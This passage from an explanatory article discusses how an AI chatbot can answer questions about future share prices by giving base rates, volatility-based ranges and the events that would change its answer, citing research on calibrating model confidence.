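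The reward used by Guo and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. They tested the method on factual questions, so it may not work as well for share prices, where a model has to recognise that even a large amount of relevant information may not help.

### What to say in place of a directional call

Declining is better than inventing a forecast, but it may leave the user's own mistaken forecast in place. If the shareholder is 80% sure that the price will rise and the chatbot only says that it can't predict prices, the shareholder may stay 80% sure. If the chatbot explains that the chance is close to 50%, the shareholder may move towards that figure, and even a partial move would reduce the expected error. That reply would fail Aggarwal's test because it contains a probability.

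An assistant can therefore give the baseline and say that it has no reason to predict anything different. For a share, the baseline could be how often similar shares have risen over a month. A single company's record is less reliable, since even 100 months of data leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The assistant can then describe the range of likely outcomes, because the size of price movements is easier to predict than their direction. A £50 share with a volatility of 40% a year typically moves about 11.5% in a month. If returns follow a bell curve centred on no change, the price in a month has roughly an 80% chance of being between £43 and £57. This range may help the shareholder more than a prediction that the price will rise or fall, for example by showing that money needed for next month's rent should not be in this share.

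*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a method that could produce such replies. It splits an answer into claims and replaces any that are too precise with broader ones that the evidence supports. "The price will reach £54" could become "the price will probably stay between £43 and £57", while a correct statement about fees would stay the same. The method improved the balance between risk and usefulness in tests on factual questions, but the tests did not cover market forecasts.

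Deciding whether to search is part of the same problem. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) prompted models to weigh the effort of getting more information against the harm of a mistake. In the paper's example, a model that is unsure about a piece of code should test it, because an error is usually worse than the extra work of a test. A model asked for next month's share price could search for the current price, its volatility and the date of the next earnings report, but any reason it found to expect a rise or a fall would very probably be one that traders had already acted on.

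Finally, the assistant can say what would change its answer. If another company agreed to buy the business for £60 a share in cash, the price would probably move close to £60 and stay there unless the deal ran into trouble. An approaching earnings report would widen the range without favouring either direction. Another optimistic article about the company's new product should not change the range or the baseline.
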